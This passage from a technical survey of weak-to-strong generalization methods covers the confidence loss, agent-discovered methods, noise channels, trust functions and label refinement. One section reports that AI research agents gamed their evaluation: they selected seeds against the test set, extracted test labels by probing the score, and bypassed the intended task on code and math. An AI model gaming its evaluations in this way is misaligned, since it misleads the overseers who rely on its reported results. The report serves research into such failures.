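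Another option is to swap the roles of the two models in the loss, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju did with the KL divergence. Let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $g$ the teacher's. Reverse cross-entropy is

$$-f\log g - (1-f)\log(1-g).$$

When the teacher assigns 50% to each answer, reverse cross-entropy is the same whatever the student answers, so the label has no effect. Ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 50%. In line with this, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty, and that combining it with ordinary cross-entropy consistently improves students. In tests with GPT-2 models on preferences for harmless replies, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that reverse cross-entropy consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

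As with the reversed KL divergence, the cost is that a confidently wrong teacher pulls the student harder.

### The confidence loss

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on text tasks changes the target that the student trains towards. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w(x)$ the teacher's, and $\hat f_t(x)$ the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The confidence loss is

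$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. This equals the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a single blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the teacher gives a review a 30% chance of being favourable and the student gives it 80%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the blended target is 0.65, so training lowers the student's confidence but does not change its answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's confidence in its answer, even though the teacher disagrees.

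Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target is always on the student's side of 50%, however confident the teacher is. The teacher can therefore directly overturn the student's answers only in the early phase, when students with much weaker teachers tend to improve, whereas they mostly copy the teacher's mistakes later.

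Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which keeps the student from giving the same answer to everything. This requires knowing how common each class is and is practical only when there are few classes. It made little difference in most settings but improved results significantly in a few.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive training. The loss failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the teacher and student were close in size and on some where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It recovered almost none of the performance gap on average when the weak label appeared in the prompt.

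EleutherAI replicated the experiments with open models and found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps. The loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that these models fall in a size range where the loss also had little effect in the original 2023 experiments, so the result does not contradict the gains for larger students.

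The correction comes from what the student learned in pretraining. The loss reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher when the two disagree. It can also make the student learn less of what the teacher was meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) imitated the confidence loss for GPT-4o-mini, whose training loss the researchers could not change, by pairing each training question with one answer from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. The student's answers became more accurate, but it picked up less of the style the teacher's answers were meant to convey. Pretraining may have taught a strong model the facts, but it cannot by itself teach the model which style its developers want.

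### Methods found by automated researchers

Wen and colleagues' AI agents searched much more widely and reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, where the best human-tuned method reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments on a pair of small Qwen models and shared their findings, at a cost of about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours.

The models judged which of two chat replies was better, whether a mathematical solution was correct, and whether a program was correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and a second that differed from it. For chat, the training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the second test set came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The second test set used AIME competition questions for mathematics and harder problems for code.

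The four human-tuned baselines included training on all weak labels and training only on the confident ones. Five of the agents' methods, not counting their best one, show how differently a student can use the same labels:

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and search | Favours labels that agree with a probe trained without labels, then tunes the student for consistency | 0.93 |
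| Noise channel | Replaces each label with an estimate of the true answer | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fits the student's features | 0.75 |
| Confidence curriculum | Trains on the teacher's more confident half, then on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Learnability smoothing | Relabels each example with a student that did not train on it, then softens labels that are hard to learn | 0.62 |

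The method in the first row relies least on the weak labels. It looks for a direction in the strong model's internal features that behaves like truth, in that the answers flip when the two replies swap places. This direction does not show which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most weak labels. It trains the student briefly on resampled weak labels, then adjusts it without any labels, rewarding confident answers that stay consistent when the replies swap places.

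### Fitting an explicit noise channel

The noise-channel method is the closest to classical work on instance-dependent noise. It estimates how likely the teacher is to give each label, depending on the example, and infers the true answer from these estimates.

1. Ask the strong base model, before any training, which reply is better. Vary the wording of the question and the order of the replies, for example with three wordings and two orders. Each version gives a margin, the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. Together, the margins provide a prior probability that reply A is better.
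2. Compute four features of each example: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they point the same way as the weak label.
3. Fit the channel, which consists of two probabilities that depend on these features. One is the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and the other is the chance that it picks A when B is better. The fit makes the observed weak labels as likely as possible.
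4. Combine the channel with the prior by Bayes' rule. This gives a posterior probability for each answer, which the method then sharpens or softens depending on how certain it is.
5. Train the student on the posteriors, refit the channel using the student's predictions, and recompute the posteriors. Do this twice.

Suppose the prior gives A an 80% chance of being better and the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B for 90% of the pairs where B is better and 10% of the pairs where A is better, the posterior for A is 31%, so the method keeps the label B. If these rates are 60% and 30%, the posterior for A is 67%, so the method changes the label to A. If the teacher picks B equally often in both cases, the label carries no information and the posterior stays at 80%.

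The weak labels alone cannot determine the channel. Suppose the prior for A is 80% across a group of pairs, and the teacher picks A on 60% of them. The teacher could be picking A on 70% of the pairs where A is better and 20% of the others, or on 60% of the pairs regardless of which is better. When the teacher picks B, the posterior for A is 60% in the first case and 80% in the second. More weak labels from the group would not distinguish the two cases, which is the obstacle that earlier theory found when noise rates are unknown. The method overcomes this by using the base model's predictions and assuming that the error rates vary smoothly with four features.

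The agreement feature also depends on the weak label, so the channel does not strictly model how the true answer produces that label. The result is safer to treat as a learned weighting of two predictions than as a calibrated probability.

The method needs a strong prior to correct any labels. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair, the base model must assign more than 70% probability to the other answer before the posterior overrides the label. If the base model assigns probabilities near 50% on every pair, the posterior will never override the labels of a teacher that does better than chance.

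This seems to be what went wrong when the researchers tried the method on a chat helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, within the noise of the evaluation. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's margins were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited the model's knowledge poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical account it was the noise channel, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached a PGR of 0.97.

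### Selecting labels that fit the student's features

Overlap density leaves the labels as they are and chooses which examples to train on. It scores each one by four signals. The first three come from the strong model's features before training, and the last comes from the weak label itself:

- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the weak label from the features
- whether the nearest neighbours have the same weak label
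- whether the example lies in a crowded region
- whether the teacher is moderately confident, at around 89% for its answer

The last signal favors moderately confident labels, because very confident ones may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. The method keeps the best-scoring half, balances the classes and fine-tunes the student on that half. The score does not separate easy features from hard ones, although the name recalls the theory of overlap examples.

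The noise channel relies on the base model's own predictions of the answers, whereas overlap density needs only features that group similar examples. However, the overlap density score can remove only mistakes that are scattered among correct labels, not those that fill a group. If the teacher mislabels all 90 inputs in a cell, a classifier can predict those labels perfectly and every neighbour has the same label, so two of the signals take their highest possible values for these examples. If 60 of the 90 are wrong, the same signals are higher for the 60 wrong labels than for the 30 right ones.

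Scattered label errors would have little effect on a student with enough data, even without filtering, so it is surprising that this selection reached 0.75. In 2024, EleutherAI tried something similar, training nearest-neighbour and logistic classifiers on Llama's features and dropping the 10% of examples on which they disagreed most with the weak labels. The students did worse than with ordinary training, and relabelling the data with the classifiers' predictions did not work either. The agents' version discards far more data, balances the classes and adds two more signals, and the agents could adjust all of these while watching the test score.

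### How much the scores overstate the methods

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so they could use the test set to choose methods. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. If chance typically shifts a run's PGR by 0.05, the best of 100 otherwise identical runs will score about 0.125 too high.

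Some agents went further and extracted test labels by changing the answer to one question at a time and checking which answer raised the score. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

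Results on tasks the agents had not optimized for are therefore better evidence. In such a test, the best method reached PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, although the researchers allowed some retuning. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code.

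In a follow-up on other safety problems, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) hid a benchmark from the agents entirely. They found that methods optimized on several benchmarks generalized, but methods optimized on only one did not. The agents of Wen and colleagues optimized only chat preferences.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a trust function, a small network that takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They train it on a dataset with known answers, such as the MMLU exam questions, then use it to score the teacher's answers on a different dataset. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

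This resembles the confidence filter that failed in 2023, but it learns from the teacher's past mistakes instead of relying directly on the teacher's stated probability. The table adds two kinds of filtering to the earlier results on five multiple-choice tests. Within each row, every student trained on the same number of examples.

| Student (teacher) | Random weak labels | Teacher's most confident labels | Trust function | Correct labels |
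|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B (OLMo2-1B) | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B (OLMo2-1B) | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-0.6B) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Filtering by the teacher's confidence barely changed the results, in line with the earlier finding. Filtering with the trust function worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, 98% of the answers the trust function kept were right, although that model answers only 52.6% of the test questions correctly.

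On chess puzzles, some students did better with filtered labels than with correct ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. It solved 43.6% when the filtered puzzles were kept but the teacher's moves were replaced with the official solutions, so the gain comes mostly from which puzzles the filter keeps. The filter tends to keep easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone does not explain the gain for this student. The OLMo2 models gained less from filtering, and the 13B student solved 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

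The students can also become teachers for larger models. Burns and colleagues found that training through a series of intermediate models raised PGR on chess, but gave only small improvements on text tasks and none on reward modelling. With trust functions at every step, a chain from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% on chess, compared with 39.1% for a chain without filtering.

Trust functions depend on the teacher going wrong in recognizable ways across datasets. They worked on new datasets with the same kind of question but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. They also need a rule for how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small sample of correct labels from the new task and choosing the lowest threshold $\theta$ for which

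$$\hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n(\theta)}} \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat r(\theta)$ is the error rate among the $n(\theta)$ sampled labels above the threshold, $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. To guarantee at most 10% wrong labels with 95% confidence, we need about 150 sampled labels above the threshold even if all of them are right. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so choosing among many thresholds weakens it.

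### Rewriting labels, and why some error remains

Label refinement uses the strong model to rewrite the weak labels before training. The prompt shows the model either several questions with the teacher's answers or one weak answer to improve, and the model writes a new answer to each question. The student then trains on the new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues ask in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) whether a student trained this way can learn what it would learn from ideal answers.

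One approach treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas. The model in effect picks a concept and then answers the question in that concept's manner. The ideal student would differ from the base model only in how often it uses each concept. The teacher uses the right mix of concepts but makes errors in its answers.

Training directly on the teacher's answers fails in this setting because the student learns the teacher's errors. Adding the base model's own answers to the training data introduces the base model's mix of concepts, which is also wrong, and the two errors do not generally cancel.

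Refinement fails for another reason. The strong model writes the new answers, so their content is as good as the strong model can make it, but the model must infer the intended concept from the weak answers. Let $q(k')$ be the ideal share of concept $k'$, and let $P(k \mid k')$ be the chance that the model infers $k$ when $k'$ is correct. For a given question, the refined answers then use concept $k$ with frequency

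$$\hat q(k) = \sum_{k'} q(k')\,P(k \mid k').$$

If the developer wants a polite persona every time and the model recognizes it from the examples 90% of the time, 10% of the refined answers come from another persona. A student that fits these answers well will use the wrong persona 10% of the time, even with more refined answers of the same kind. This error shrinks quickly when the weak answers clearly distinguish the concepts, but it can stay large when the teacher's errors make the right concept look like a different one.

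Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does reach the target. It sorts the strong model's answers by concept, uses the weak model's answers only to find out which concepts the developer wants and how often, and then trains the strong model on its own answers from those concepts. This works only if the concepts are distinguishable and the weak model's version of each one resembles the right concept more than any other.

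In a small test, the researchers taught GPT-4o-mini a persona using answers from four weaker models. Training on the weak answers reduced its accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. Grouping the strong model's answers and training on the group closest to the weak answers preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The researchers caution that this procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where it is much less clear what the groups would be.

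The theorem concerns whether the student reaches the ideal, so a student can still outperform its teacher under these conditions. It also makes the strict assumption that the student can represent the teacher's errors, and linear theory predicts that the student will also inherit them in that case.

### Where the corrections come from

Each method combines the weak labels with some other source of information, and it can correct only the mistakes that this source exposes.

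| Method | Assumption | What corrects the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust loss | Wrong labels are a minority among similar inputs | Other weak labels |
| Filtering by teacher confidence | The teacher is less sure when it is wrong | The teacher's probabilities |
| Confidence loss | The student is usually right when it disagrees | The student's pretraining |
| Noise channel | The base model has useful opinions, and error rates follow simple features | The base model's answers |
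| Overlap density | Wrong labels do not fit their neighbours | The student's features |
| Trust function | The teacher errs in similar ways on a labelled dataset | Correct labels from another dataset |
| Label refinement | The strong model can infer the intent from weak answers | The strong model's own answers |

The methods differ most on mistakes that the teacher and the strong model share. The confidence loss and the noise channel reinforce such a mistake because the two models agree on it, and refinement may copy it into a new answer. Selection by overlap density may even favor it. A trust function can still detect it, having learned from correct labels what the teacher's activations look like when the teacher is wrong. But it can only discard the label, so the student has to learn the right answer from other examples.
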